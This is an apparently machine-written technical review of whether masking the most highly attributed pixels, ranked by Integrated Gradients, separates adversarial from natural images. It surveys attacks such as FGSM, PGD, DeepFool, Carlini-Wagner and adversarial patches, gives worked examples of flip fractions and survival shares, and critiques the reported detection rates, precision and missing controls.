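# Stability of Feature Attributions under Masking for Adversarial and Natural Inputs

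## Adversarial examples, feature attributions and masking

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually imperceptibly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. A feature attribution scores each feature of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, by how much it contributed to the model's output. Together, the scores form an attribution map. Masking, or occlusion, means replacing some features with a neutral value, such as black for pixels, and running the model again.

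*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha et al., 2019) proposed that a classifier's wrong prediction on an adversarial image depends on a small set of highly attributed pixels, so masking those pixels changes the prediction more readily than it would on a natural image. If this holds widely, masking provides a test that needs little computation for attacks that a human viewer would miss. How widely it holds depends on the attack, the images and the measure used.

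Most of the experiments use image classifiers. These networks take in pixel values, return a score for each label, and predict the label with the highest score. The margin is the difference between the two highest scores, and it is zero at the decision boundary between two labels.

### How attackers make adversarial examples

A classifier gives an image x the label C(x). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines a targeted adversarial example as an image x′ close to x for which C(x′) is a wrong label chosen by the attacker. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do. "Close" can mean that no pixel changes by more than some limit (the L∞ distance), that the Euclidean length of the whole change is small (L2), or that few pixels change at all (L0). The changes can be tiny. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3, a classifier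 for ImageNet photographs, by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes are enough. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, and the weights have average size m, then shifting every pixel by ε in the harmful direction moves the score by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel shifts by only ε. The paper's Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) applies this to neural networks. It computes the gradient of the loss L (the error that training reduces) with respect to the pixels, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

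*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) extended FGSM into the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which takes many small FGSM steps and clips the image after each one so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used projected gradient descent (PGD) as its standard adversary. PGD also takes repeated steps within that limit, but it starts from random points and continues until the loss stops rising.

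FGSM, BIM and PGD all use a fixed perturbation budget ε to raise the loss, and none of them stops when the label changes. PGD therefore tends to push an image far into the wrong class, as does BIM, which takes enough steps to reach the edge of the permitted range. The effect of FGSM's single step is harder to predict. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%, which is deep in the wrong class. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM with a small ε only halved the accuracy of Inception v3, so many of the altered images never crossed the boundary. They call every output of an attack "adversarial", even if the model classifies it correctly. The definition above includes only misclassified outputs, so percentages from different experiments are comparable only if the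 experimenters treated failed attacks in the same way.

*Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019) describes the opposite strategy, which is to make the perturbation as small as possible subject to a condition on the loss. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack of this kind. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It then multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to make sure the image crosses the boundary. On the ImageNet network GoogLeNet, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's norm, against 4.7% for FGSM.

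The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty, which stops falling once the target label's score exceeds all the others by κ. With κ = 0, Carlini and Wagner's usual setting, the image stops at the decision boundary, about where DeepFool leaves it. A larger κ moves the image further into the target class's region, so a CW image can be classified marginally or confidently, depending on κ.

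Adversarial patches are visible by design. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised a sticker that makes a classifier assign a chosen label to almost any scene. When they put a "toaster" sticker on a table and photographed it, the classifier returned "toaster" with 99% confidence, which is far into the wrong class. The sticker alters one region of the image, whereas FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool spread their changes over the whole image.

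### Feature attribution and Integrated Gradients

A pixel's contribution can be measured only against a reference. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) start from the idea that people assign blame to a cause by imagining it absent. They represent absence with a baseline x′, which is a neutral input. For object recognition they chose a black image, which contains no object and gets a score near zero from the networks. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) keeps that definition of the baseline. The attribution of a score F(x) relative to x′ is a list of numbers, one for each feature.

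The gradient of the score looks like a natural candidate, but it fails wherever the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Between the baseline x′ = 0 and the input x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1. The slope at x = 2 is nevertheless zero, so the gradient gives no credit to the only feature there is. Their own method, Integrated Gradients (IG), adds up the gradients along the straight path from baseline to input:

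IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that IG attributions always sum to the change in output, F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, one approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path, which they found accurate to within 5%, and checks the total against the change in score.

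A linear score makes the calculation easy to do by hand. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs using three pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and computes F(x) = 5x₁ + 2x₂ − 3x₃ + 0.1. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". The gradient is the same everywhere (5, 2 and −3), so each integral is the pixel's weight, and with a black baseline the attribution is weight times brightness. For the image (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), the score is 2.9 and the attributions are 3, 1 and −1.2.

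| Pixel | Weight | Brightness | IG attribution | Score with this pixel masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 4.1 |

The attributions sum to 2.8, which is the score of the image (2.9) minus the score of the black baseline (0.1). Pixel 3 has a negative attribution because it counts as evidence for "dog".

The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ also gives any pixel that is already black an attribution of zero, whatever its weight. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) lists this among the drawbacks of a zero baseline, since dark features never appear on the map even if the model relies on their being dark.

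An attribution map explains one score, normally that of the predicted class, which for an adversarial image is the wrong class. If an attack changes the prediction from "yawl" to "banana", the map of the clean image explains the "yawl" score and the map of the attacked image explains the "banana" score.

### Masking, as a source of attributions and as a test of them

Jha and colleagues describe masking with a function G(x, M), which copies x and replaces each feature in the set M with its baseline value. With a black baseline, G blackens the pixels in M.

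Masking can produce attributions without gradients, by covering one feature at a time, leaving the others in place, and recording how far the score drops. When the score is the predicted class's probability, this drop is called the leave-one-out (LOO) score. In the cat-and-dog example, masking pixel 1 lowers the score from 2.9 to −0.1, a drop of 3.0, which equals the pixel's IG attribution. Masking and IG agree on every linear score.

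IG attributions and masking scores differ once features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues work out IG for F = min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path, IG attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. Masking either feature reduces the output to 0, so each gets a masking score of 1, and the scores sum to twice the actual change in output. Masking scores can also sum to too little. With F = max(x₁, x₂) and an input of (1, 1), masking either feature alone leaves the output unchanged, so both score zero.

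Masking can also test attributions produced by other methods. The experimenter ranks the features by attribution, masks the top-ranked ones and observes how the output changes. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss an early version in which the experimenter randomly varies the brightness of the top-ranked pixels, and a large drop in score counts in favour of the attribution method. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) compares methods using insertion and deletion curves, which apply the same principle by tracking the score as the top-ranked pixels are restored or removed.

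Jha and colleagues use this test to judge the input rather than the attribution method. They take the IG ranking as given, mask a growing share of the pixels with the highest positive attributions, and treat an early label change as a sign of attack, whereas evaluations of attribution methods treat it as a sign of a good ranking. For a single image, the result is a flip fraction, the smallest share of these pixels whose masking changes the label. For a dataset, it is a survival share, the proportion of images that keep their label at a given level of masking.

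A difficulty for both readings is that a photograph with scattered black pixels may resemble nothing in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score may drop for that reason alone. They found no empirical test that could separate the side effects of altering the image from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they argued for IG from axioms instead. Comparing clean with adversarial images under identical masking helps somewhat, since the side effects occur in both, though not necessarily equally.

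### Three meanings of "stable"

Researchers call attributions stable or unstable in answer to three different questions.

Jha and colleagues measure whether the predicted label survives masking of the top features. They use the attribution map only to choose which pixels to cover, so the measurement concerns the stability of the prediction. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) reports a related measurement on small colour photographs, in which a mask slides across the whole image regardless of attribution and the experimenters record how the model's confidence responds. Adversarial images are again less stable than natural ones.

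The attribution shift is the distance between the attribution maps computed before and after a small change to the input. Usually the change must leave the predicted label the same. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), for instance, includes a search within a fixed radius for the perturbation that changes the map most without changing the prediction. In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) instead add random noise and use the resulting shift, together with the change in the class scores, to detect attacks. They call the shift "attribution sensitivity", a name Jha and colleagues had already given to the survival share, which is an unrelated quantity.

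The attribution map of an adversarial image can differ visibly from that of its clean original, as Bhusal and colleagues show with pairs of maps. Jha and colleagues show a handwritten 9 that a model classifies as a 4 after an attack, with the top of the digit now counting against the predicted label. This comparison requires both images, but a deployed detector has only the image it is given, which it can mask or add noise to.

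A "yes" to one of these questions does not imply a "yes" to another. In the cat-and-dog classifier, masking can change the label, since blackening pixel 1 flips it, but shifting every pixel by 0.01 changes no attribution by more than 0.05. With a linear score over very many pixels, an imperceptible attack can change the label while the map for the "cat" score stays almost the same. If each map instead explains the predicted class's score, the attack reverses the sign of every attribution, because the "dog" score is minus the "cat" score. Whether the clean and adversarial maps differ therefore depends partly on which score the experimenter chose to explain.

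In deep networks, the attribution map can change a great deal while the predicted label stays the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises constructions for several gradient-based methods in which a small perturbation changes the map drastically but nearly preserves the prediction. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient can jump from one piece to the next although its score does not. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the usual measurements largely ignore differences in the model's outputs, so a weakness of the network can be mistaken for a weakness of the attribution method.

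An input with an unusual attribution map can still have a stable prediction. Bhusal and colleagues argue that in complex image collections, clean images tend to lie close to decision boundaries, while adversarial images often lie far from any training data, where added noise makes little further difference. If so, an adversarial image's class scores can change less under noise than the original's, even when the two images have very different maps.

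## Defining attribution sensitivity for a dataset

Jha and colleagues mask each image in steps to find its flip fraction, then compute a dataset's survival share from its images' flip fractions.

### The flip fraction of one image

The procedure needs a model M, an image x with k pixels, a baseline and a step size ε:

1. Compute the IG attribution of every pixel for the label the model predicts.
2. Sort the pixels from highest attribution to lowest, and keep only the m pixels with a positive attribution.
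3. Set δ = ε and mask the top ⌈δm⌉ pixels, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.
4. Run the model on the masked image. If the label is the same as before, raise δ by ε and mask again.
5. Stop when the label changes, or when all m pixels are black and it still has not changed.

The value of δ at which the label changes is the flip fraction, ρ(M, x). Some images keep their label even with all m pixels black, and their ρ counts as larger than 1. The ranking comes from the unmasked image and stays fixed as pixels turn black.

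In the cat-and-dog classifier, only pixels 1 and 2 have positive attributions, so m = 2. With ε = 0.5, the first step masks pixel 1 and changes the label to "dog", so the flip fraction is 0.5.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) groups the usual masking tests of attribution methods under the name "pixel flipping". Most of these tests track the class score, whereas the flip fraction tracks only the label. Researchers who study text models use measures similar to the flip fraction. Attention weights set how much a model draws on each part of a text, and *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) reports the fraction of these weights that the experimenters had to remove before the model's decision first changed.

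*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), which masks text in steps of 5%, points out that label flips show when an input crosses a class boundary but not how much the probability changes. The flip fraction therefore depends on the margin as well as on the masked pixels. Suppose the constant in the cat-and-dog score were 1.1 instead of 0.1. The attributions would not change, but masking pixel 1 would leave a score of 0.9, which still means "cat". The label would change only after both positive pixels were black, so ρ would be 1 instead of 0.5.

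### The survival share of a dataset

For a dataset X with |X| images, Jha and colleagues define

S(M, X, δ) = 1 − |{x in X : ρ(M, x) ≤ δ}| / |X|

The fraction on the right is the proportion of images whose label has changed by masking level δ, and S is the proportion whose label has not changed. An image whose label changes at exactly δ counts as changed.

Suppose five clean images have flip fractions of 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and "never", and five adversarial images have flip fractions of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50. At δ = 0.2, one clean image has flipped, so S = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 for the clean set. Three adversarial images have flipped, so S = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 for the adversarial set.

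| Masking level δ | S, clean images | S, adversarial images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

S never rises as δ grows, but the difference between the two datasets moves up and down, so a result at a single δ gives little information about the rest of the curve. The choice of δ also affects detection. A detector that flags every image with ρ ≤ 0.2 catches three of the five adversarial images and wrongly flags one of the five clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 20%. A threshold of 0.1 catches the same three with no false alarms. Catching all five requires a threshold of 0.5, which also flags three clean images.

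Jha and colleagues call S "attribution sensitivity", but S is higher when more images keep their label, so the most stable dataset has the highest "sensitivity". Elsewhere they use the word in its ordinary sense, describing adversarial examples as "less robust (more sensitive)" than the originals and writing that an attack must have a smaller attribution sensitivity, like that of original inputs, to avoid detection. By their formula, the original inputs should have the larger S, so an attacker would have to raise it. Calling S the "survival share" and 1 − S the "flip share" avoids this confusion. Jha and colleagues mostly report labels kept for clean images and labels changed for adversarial images, so a reader has to convert one before comparing them.

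### Is one masked image enough?

The procedure tries only a few of the possible masks. Jha and colleagues define stability over a much larger set, which they call the causal neighbourhood of x:

N_δ(x) = {G(x, T) : T is any subset of the ⌈δk⌉ features with the highest attributions}

An input is "δ robust" if the model gives the same label to every image in this set. In an image of 10,000 pixels, the top 1% is 100 pixels, which allow 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) different masks, too many to test.

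Jha and colleagues offer a theorem about masks that contain only positively attributed features. According to the theorem, if any such mask within the top share δ changes the label, then masking all of those features together changes it too. Running the model once, on the most heavily masked image, would then show whether any of the 10³⁰ masks changes the label. They say this follows from the model's "monotonicity", meaning that masking one more positively attributed feature never moves the model back towards its original label, but they do not prove that models behave this way.

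In a model with a single linear score, such as the cat-and-dog classifier, masking any group of pixels lowers the score by exactly the sum of their attributions, so each additional positive pixel lowers it further. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call this property Sensitivity-n when it holds for every group of n features. IG always has it when n is the total number of features, because that case is completeness. Ancona and colleagues prove that IG has it for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. An attribution map has only one number per feature, so it cannot represent how features interact.

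The theorem can fail with only two interacting features. Let F = 1 − 2(x₁ + x₂) + 5x₁x₂, with "cat" for a positive score and "dog" for a negative one. The input (1, 1) scores 2, and the baseline (0, 0) scores 1. Along the straight path from the baseline to the input, both features equal α, so the slope with respect to each is −2 + 5α, which averages 0.5. Each feature therefore gets an IG attribution of 0.5, and together they account for the rise from 1 to 2. Masking either feature alone gives F = −1, which changes the label to "dog". Masking both gives F = 1, so the label is "cat" again even though more of the input is masked.

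The two features support "cat" only in combination. When one is masked, the other counts against "cat", and when both are masked, nothing does. Based on the attributions, masking one feature should lower the score by 0.5, but it actually lowers it by 3.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about methods that, like IG, satisfy completeness and give a feature the attribution it would have on its own whenever the model contains no interactions. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, such attributions cannot in general beat random guessing about how the output responds when a feature changes near its current value. In particular, a positive attribution does not guarantee that raising the feature raises the output. Masking moves a feature all the way to the baseline, outside the range the theorems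 cover, so they do not rule out monotone behaviour under masking on ordinary photographs. But experimenters have to check for it, since the sign of an IG score does not establish it.

Ancona and colleagues measured how closely attributions track the effect of masking in trained networks. For each input, they masked 100 random groups of n features and correlated the sum of each group's attributions with the resulting change in output. On a very shallow network that classifies film reviews, the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every n because the network behaves almost linearly. On Inception v3, which Jha and colleagues used for their adversarial-patch experiments, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting the attribution's sign. This is a problem for the flip fraction because the procedure can mask a pixel only if its attribution has the right sign.

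### Step size and the masks in between

If the theorem held, an experimenter could mask once at level δ and count the changed labels. Because it doesn't, the result depends on the step size ε. In the two-feature counterexample, an experimenter using ε = 0.5 masks one feature first, sees the label flip and records ρ = 0.5. With ε = 1, the experimenter masks both features at once, gets "cat" and records no flip. For a dataset containing only this input, the survival share at δ = 1 is therefore 0 with the smaller step and 1 with the larger. Halving the step keeps all the old masking levels and adds new ones between them, which can lower ρ but never raise it, so coarse steps tend to overstate the survival share.

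An image's label can change at one masking level and return to the original at a higher one. The flip share counts every image whose label has changed at any level up to δ, so it can exceed the share of images whose label is changed at exactly δ. A plot of "changed labels" against masking level could show either share.

Real masking curves can be irregular. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show examples from digit classification that depart from the expected steep drop in the class's score. They also explain that smaller steps require more runs of the model, and that removing only one or a few pixels at a time can itself have adversarial effects. Some researchers compromise by removing a number of pixels equal to the image's width at each step.

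Rounding also adds a small distortion when there are few features. In the cat-and-dog example with ε = 0.1, ⌈0.1 × 2⌉ = 1, so the first step masks pixel 1 and the procedure returns ρ = 0.1, although half the positive pixels are masked. With thousands of pixels, the error is negligible.

Even the finest step tests only nested masks, which cover the top pixel, then the top two, then the top three. An image that passes may still change label when a different selection of the same pixels is masked. Later in 2019, *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, by Jha, Raj and colleagues, replaced this sequence with random sampling. The method selects features to mask with a probability proportional to the absolute value of the attribution divided by the feature's value, and reports the share of masked samples that keep the label. In the cat-and-dog example these ratios are 5,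 2 and 3. If each sample masks one pixel, half of the samples mask pixel 1 and change the label, so the confidence is 0.5. The third pixel can now be chosen even though its attribution is negative. The derivation explicitly assumes that linear effects dominate the attributions, but the measurement does not use one heavily masked image to represent all the others.

### Which pixels count, and which score

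Jha and colleagues define δ as a share of all k pixels in their definition of the neighbourhood, but as a share of the m pixels with positive attributions in their algorithm. For an image of 90,000 pixels, 30,000 of them positive, δ = 0.4% means 360 pixels under the definition and 120 under the algorithm. The number of pixels the algorithm masks also depends on how many are positive in each image. If an attack raised the number of positive pixels to 45,000, the same δ would mask 180 pixels of the adversarial image but only 120 of the original, and the extra masking could account for some of the extra flips. They plot their MNIST results against the percentage of attributions masked and their ImageNet results for digital attacks against the fraction of pixels, so equal values of δ on the two datasets need not mean equal amounts of masking.

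One could instead count the share of the total attribution that the masked pixels carry. *Is Attention Interpretable?* makes a similar measurement for attention and finds that the decision usually changed only after a high fraction of the total attention weight was removed. For images, the share of pixels masked and the share of attribution they carry could differ greatly, because a few features hold much of the attribution in ImageNet photographs, as the paper on the confidence metric shows.

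The choice of score matters as well. Jha and colleagues explain only the predicted class and leave out tests against each alternative label, which become difficult when there are many labels. But the predicted label depends on how the scores compare, and masking changes the other classes' scores too, so monotonicity can fail even if every score is linear. Suppose a classifier computes a "cat" score of 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 and a "dog" score of 2x₂, and predicts the class with the higher score. For the input (1, 1) and a black baseline, the attributions for "cat" are 2 and 1, both positive.

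| Masked pixels | "Cat" score | "Dog" score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 2 | Cat |
| Pixel 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Dog |
| Pixels 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0 | Cat |

Pixel 2 raises the score for "cat", but it raises the score for "dog" more, so masking it brings the original label back. Explaining the difference between the two scores would avoid the problem here. Pixel 2 would get an attribution of −1, so the procedure would never mask it, and the theorem would hold. With a thousand ImageNet labels, however, each prediction has 999 such differences, and a pixel's attribution can be positive for some and negative for others.

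### What replaces a masked pixel

The baseline affects the survival share in two ways, because IG measures attributions against it and masking fills pixels with it. A black baseline can hide the most important evidence. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) gives the example of skin-cancer images, where black is strongly associated with melanoma. IG attributes almost nothing to the dark lesion, so Jha and colleagues' procedure would rank its pixels near the bottom, and blackening them would hardly change the image anyway. The survival share could then be high simply because the mask missed the evidence.

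Wickstrøm and colleagues advise against filling with zeros when images have black backgrounds, since the network's output may not change. On MNIST, where the backgrounds are black, a black fill also affects clean and attacked images differently. A clean background pixel has an attribution of zero, so the procedure never masks it. An attack such as FGSM can brighten that pixel slightly and give it a positive attribution, and masking then returns it to black. Masking with black can therefore undo part of the attack, which masking with grey would not do.

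Even a small error in the fill can matter. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses synthetic images whose background colour, (20, 20, 20), is the correct baseline by construction. IG and one-at-a-time occlusion pass its faithfulness tests with that colour but fail with pure black, which differs by 20 levels out of 255. Photographs have no known correct baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines several candidates, each of which makes its own assumption about what a missing feature looks like. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that the first part of the path from a black image passes through inputs unlike any training data, where training did not constrain the gradients that IG sums. A mean-colour image is closer to the data but can still be very atypical.

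On ImageNet, the choice of baseline strongly affects the quality of IG's maps. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares baselines on 500 images using DiffID, a quality score where higher is better. IG scores 0.156 with a zero image, 0.272 with a mean-colour image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. A better ranking would place the pixels the model relies on higher, which should lower flip fractions for both clean and adversarial images, though not necessarily by the same amount.

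Changing the fill can reverse a comparison even when the attributions stay fixed. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, report that different fills, from the mean colour to synthetic image content, lead to contradictory rankings of attribution methods. Wickstrøm and colleagues compared three methods on MNIST, using a score on which lower is better. Layer-wise relevance propagation came last (25.19) when they filled with random noise, but first (19.31) when they filled with a blurred version of the image. Both fills are common in the literature, so a researcher could pick whichever gave the preferred result. To address this, Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the methods under many settings and combine the ranks. The equivalent for survival shares would be to compute S for clean and adversarial images under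 several baselines and step sizes, and to trust a difference between them only if it keeps the same sign throughout.

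## Masking the most important pixels: results for clean and adversarial images

In 2019, Jha and colleagues measured how masking affects clean and adversarial images on MNIST and ImageNet. They ranked the pixels with IG and masked them in black. They tested four attacks that spread small changes over the whole image (FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and CW) and, separately, two methods of making adversarial patches. In every comparison they report, the adversarial images changed label more often than the clean ones at the same masking level.

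### Attacks spread over the whole image

Most clean MNIST images keep their label when their most important pixels are masked. The share is 94% with the top 10% of attributions masked and 81% with the top 20% masked. Masking the top 20% changes the label on 72% of FGSM images, 67% of DeepFool images, 53% of CW images and 68% of PGD images.

Labels on ImageNet photographs change much more easily. Masking the top 0.1% of pixels leaves the label unchanged on 82% of clean photographs, and masking the top 0.4% does so on 67%. The table converts each dataset's results at the higher masking level to the share of images that keep their label.

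| Images | MNIST, top 20% masked | ImageNet, top 0.4% masked |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81% | 67% |
| FGSM | 28% | 24%, 29% and 25% (ε = 2, 5 and 10) |
| PGD | 32% | 29% |
| DeepFool | 33% | 5% |
| CW | 47% | 3% |

The smallest gap between clean and adversarial images is 34 percentage points, for CW on MNIST. Jha and colleagues do not say how many images they attacked in these experiments, but even with only 100 per attack, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The smaller differences are less certain: with 100 images, each figure for FGSM on ImageNet would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the differences between the results for the three strengths of FGSM may be due to chance.

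CW images are, oddly, the most stable of the four attacks' images on MNIST and the least stable on ImageNet. DeepFool and CW usually leave an image close to the decision boundary, which probably explains why their images change label most often on ImageNet, but doesn't explain the MNIST result. Jha and colleagues do not report κ, which determines how far a CW image goes past the boundary. They also do not name the networks or say whether they excluded images that an attack had failed to get misclassified. A weak FGSM attack could leave many such images.

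"Stability of Feature Attributions under Masking for Adversarial and Natural Inputs" describes natural images as robust to masking their most important pixels, which is a generous reading of the ImageNet results. The predicted label changed for a third of the clean photographs when at most one pixel in 250 was turned black. Predictions on many clean photographs therefore also depend on a small set of pixels, and clean and adversarial images differ only in degree.

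### Adversarial patches

The patch experiments are better documented. Jha and colleagues applied each of three patches to 1,000 ImageNet images and classified them with Inception v3. They made the banana and toaster patches with Brown and colleagues' method, at a patch size of 25%, and a 50 × 50 pixel baseball patch with a related method called LaVAN (localized and visible adversarial noise). They then masked the images that the model had given the attacker's label.

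| Patch | Images fooled, out of 1,000 | Label changed with top 0.4% masked | Images that kept the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 347 | 99.71% | 1 |
| Toaster | 376 | 98.14% | 7 |
| Baseball | 747 | 99.20% | 6 |

Attribution concentrates on an adversarial patch because the attacker designs it to work in any scene. Brown and colleagues optimised their patch this way, so the evidence for "toaster" has to come from the patch itself. They describe the patch as "extremely salient" to the network. By completeness, if the rest of the scene contributes little to the toaster score, the patch's pixels must receive most of the attribution. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) adds that an image classifier gives each picture only one label, so a sufficiently strong toaster signal overrides every other object in view.

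Jha and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a yawl, a type of sailing boat. In the original, the top 2% of positively attributed pixels include the people on board. After the banana patch is added, the top 2% no longer include them, and most of the masked pixels lie on the patch.

A mask covering 0.4% of the image could cover 14% of the baseball patch if all the masked pixels fell on it. Inception v3 normally takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, so a mask of this size contains about 358 pixels.

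Jha and colleagues also varied the patch size from 25% to 40% and found smaller patches easier to detect. They suggest that attackers therefore face a trade-off, since a small sticker fits on more surfaces but concentrates attribution more. They report that masking 0.4% changed "nearly 80%" of labels in this experiment, well below the 98% to 99% in the table, and do not explain the difference. They call 25% the smallest size that fooled the network consistently, although the two patches of that size succeeded on little more than a third of the images. Their high detection rates are experimental results, whereas some other defences offer guarantees against patches of limited size.

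### A changed label is not a corrected label

All of these percentages measure how often masking changes the label. If an attack turns "yawl" into "banana" and masking then turns "banana" into "umbrella", the image counts as detected, although the classifier is still wrong. This is enough for a system that passes suspicious images to a person, but one that works unaided must recover the correct label. In their later paper on a confidence metric, Jha and colleagues write that masking the patched yawl image restores "yawl" in many of the samples, but they do not say how often this happens across a dataset.

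Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI), a related detector from 2018, works on face recognition. It strengthens the neurons associated with visible features such as eyes and noses, weakens the others, and flags an image if the prediction changes. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, re-ran it on images attacked with CW. In one run, AmI flagged all 1,320 images that had fooled the original classifier, but its own prediction was wrong for every one.

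### The masking test as a detector

A detector based on the ImageNet results would mask the most important 0.4% of pixels in each image and flag the image if its label changed. It would catch 71% of PGD images but also flag 33% of clean images.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 incoming images are PGD attacks. The detector flags 71 of them and misses 29. It also flags 33% of the 9,900 clean images, which is about 3,267 false alarms. Only 71 of the 3,338 alarms are real, a precision of about 2.1%. An alarm therefore raises the chance that an image is an attack from 1% to about 2.1%, and a pass lowers it to about 0.4%.

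Catching more attacks would barely raise precision. Even if the detector caught all 100, precision would reach only 3%, because the clean images would still cause the same number of false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real while the detector still catches 71% of attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 33% to about 0.7%. Masking fewer pixels does not lower it that far, since the rate is still 18% when only 0.1% are masked. On MNIST, masking 20% gives a false-alarm rate of 19% and a precision of about 3.5% under the same assumptions.

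The test looks much better on a dataset with equal numbers of clean and PGD images, where 68% of its alarms would be real. An experiment with no clean images could not reveal the problem, and Ma and Ye found that AmI's original test set contained only adversarial images. In the run described above, AmI caught all 1,320 successful attacks but also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images on which the attack had failed and the classifier was still right. Jha and colleagues did report results for clean images, so the precision of their test can be calculated.

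A defender would also have to choose a masking level before knowing which attack to expect, and the levels Jha and colleagues highlight differ fifty-fold, from 20% on MNIST to 0.4% on ImageNet. AmI's detection rates were sensitive to a comparable setting. Its developers had reported a rate of 0.97 for one patch attack, but Ma and Ye got 0.19 with the default settings and could reproduce 0.97 only by changing one parameter from 60 to 8. They needed other values, from 12 to 19, to match the reported rates for attacks that used glasses, FGSM or BIM. The masking test may be less sensitive to its setting, but results at one highlighted level per dataset are not enough to tell.

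### Two missing controls

Jha and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a small set of highly attributed pixels causes the wrong decision. Two comparisons they did not make would help test this explanation.

One comparison is to mask the same number of pixels at random. Black dots may disturb a network wherever they fall, because they look unlike its training images. If random dots changed the labels of adversarial images nearly as often as dots on the top-ranked pixels, the attributions would add little. Researchers who evaluate attribution methods routinely include this comparison. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), for example, removes the pixels each method ranks highest, retrains the network, and compares the drop in accuracy with the drop under a random ranking.

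There is some evidence that random changes, made without an attribution map, can separate clean from adversarial images. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) describes a defence that replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones. Changing as many as 1% of the pixels did not alter the classification of a clean image, but on attacked images the method recovered a significant portion of the correct labels, which shows that adversarial images can be unusually fragile. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) showed that an attacker who knew about the defence could reduce the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%. Replacing a pixel with a neighbouring one is a much smaller change than blacking it out, so the pixel deflection experiment is no substitute for the control.

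The ranking probably does matter for patches. If 358 masked pixels were scattered at random over a 299 × 299 image, only about ten would land on the baseball patch, and ten black dots seem unlikely to break the pattern in 99% of cases. The control would be easy to run and would settle the question.

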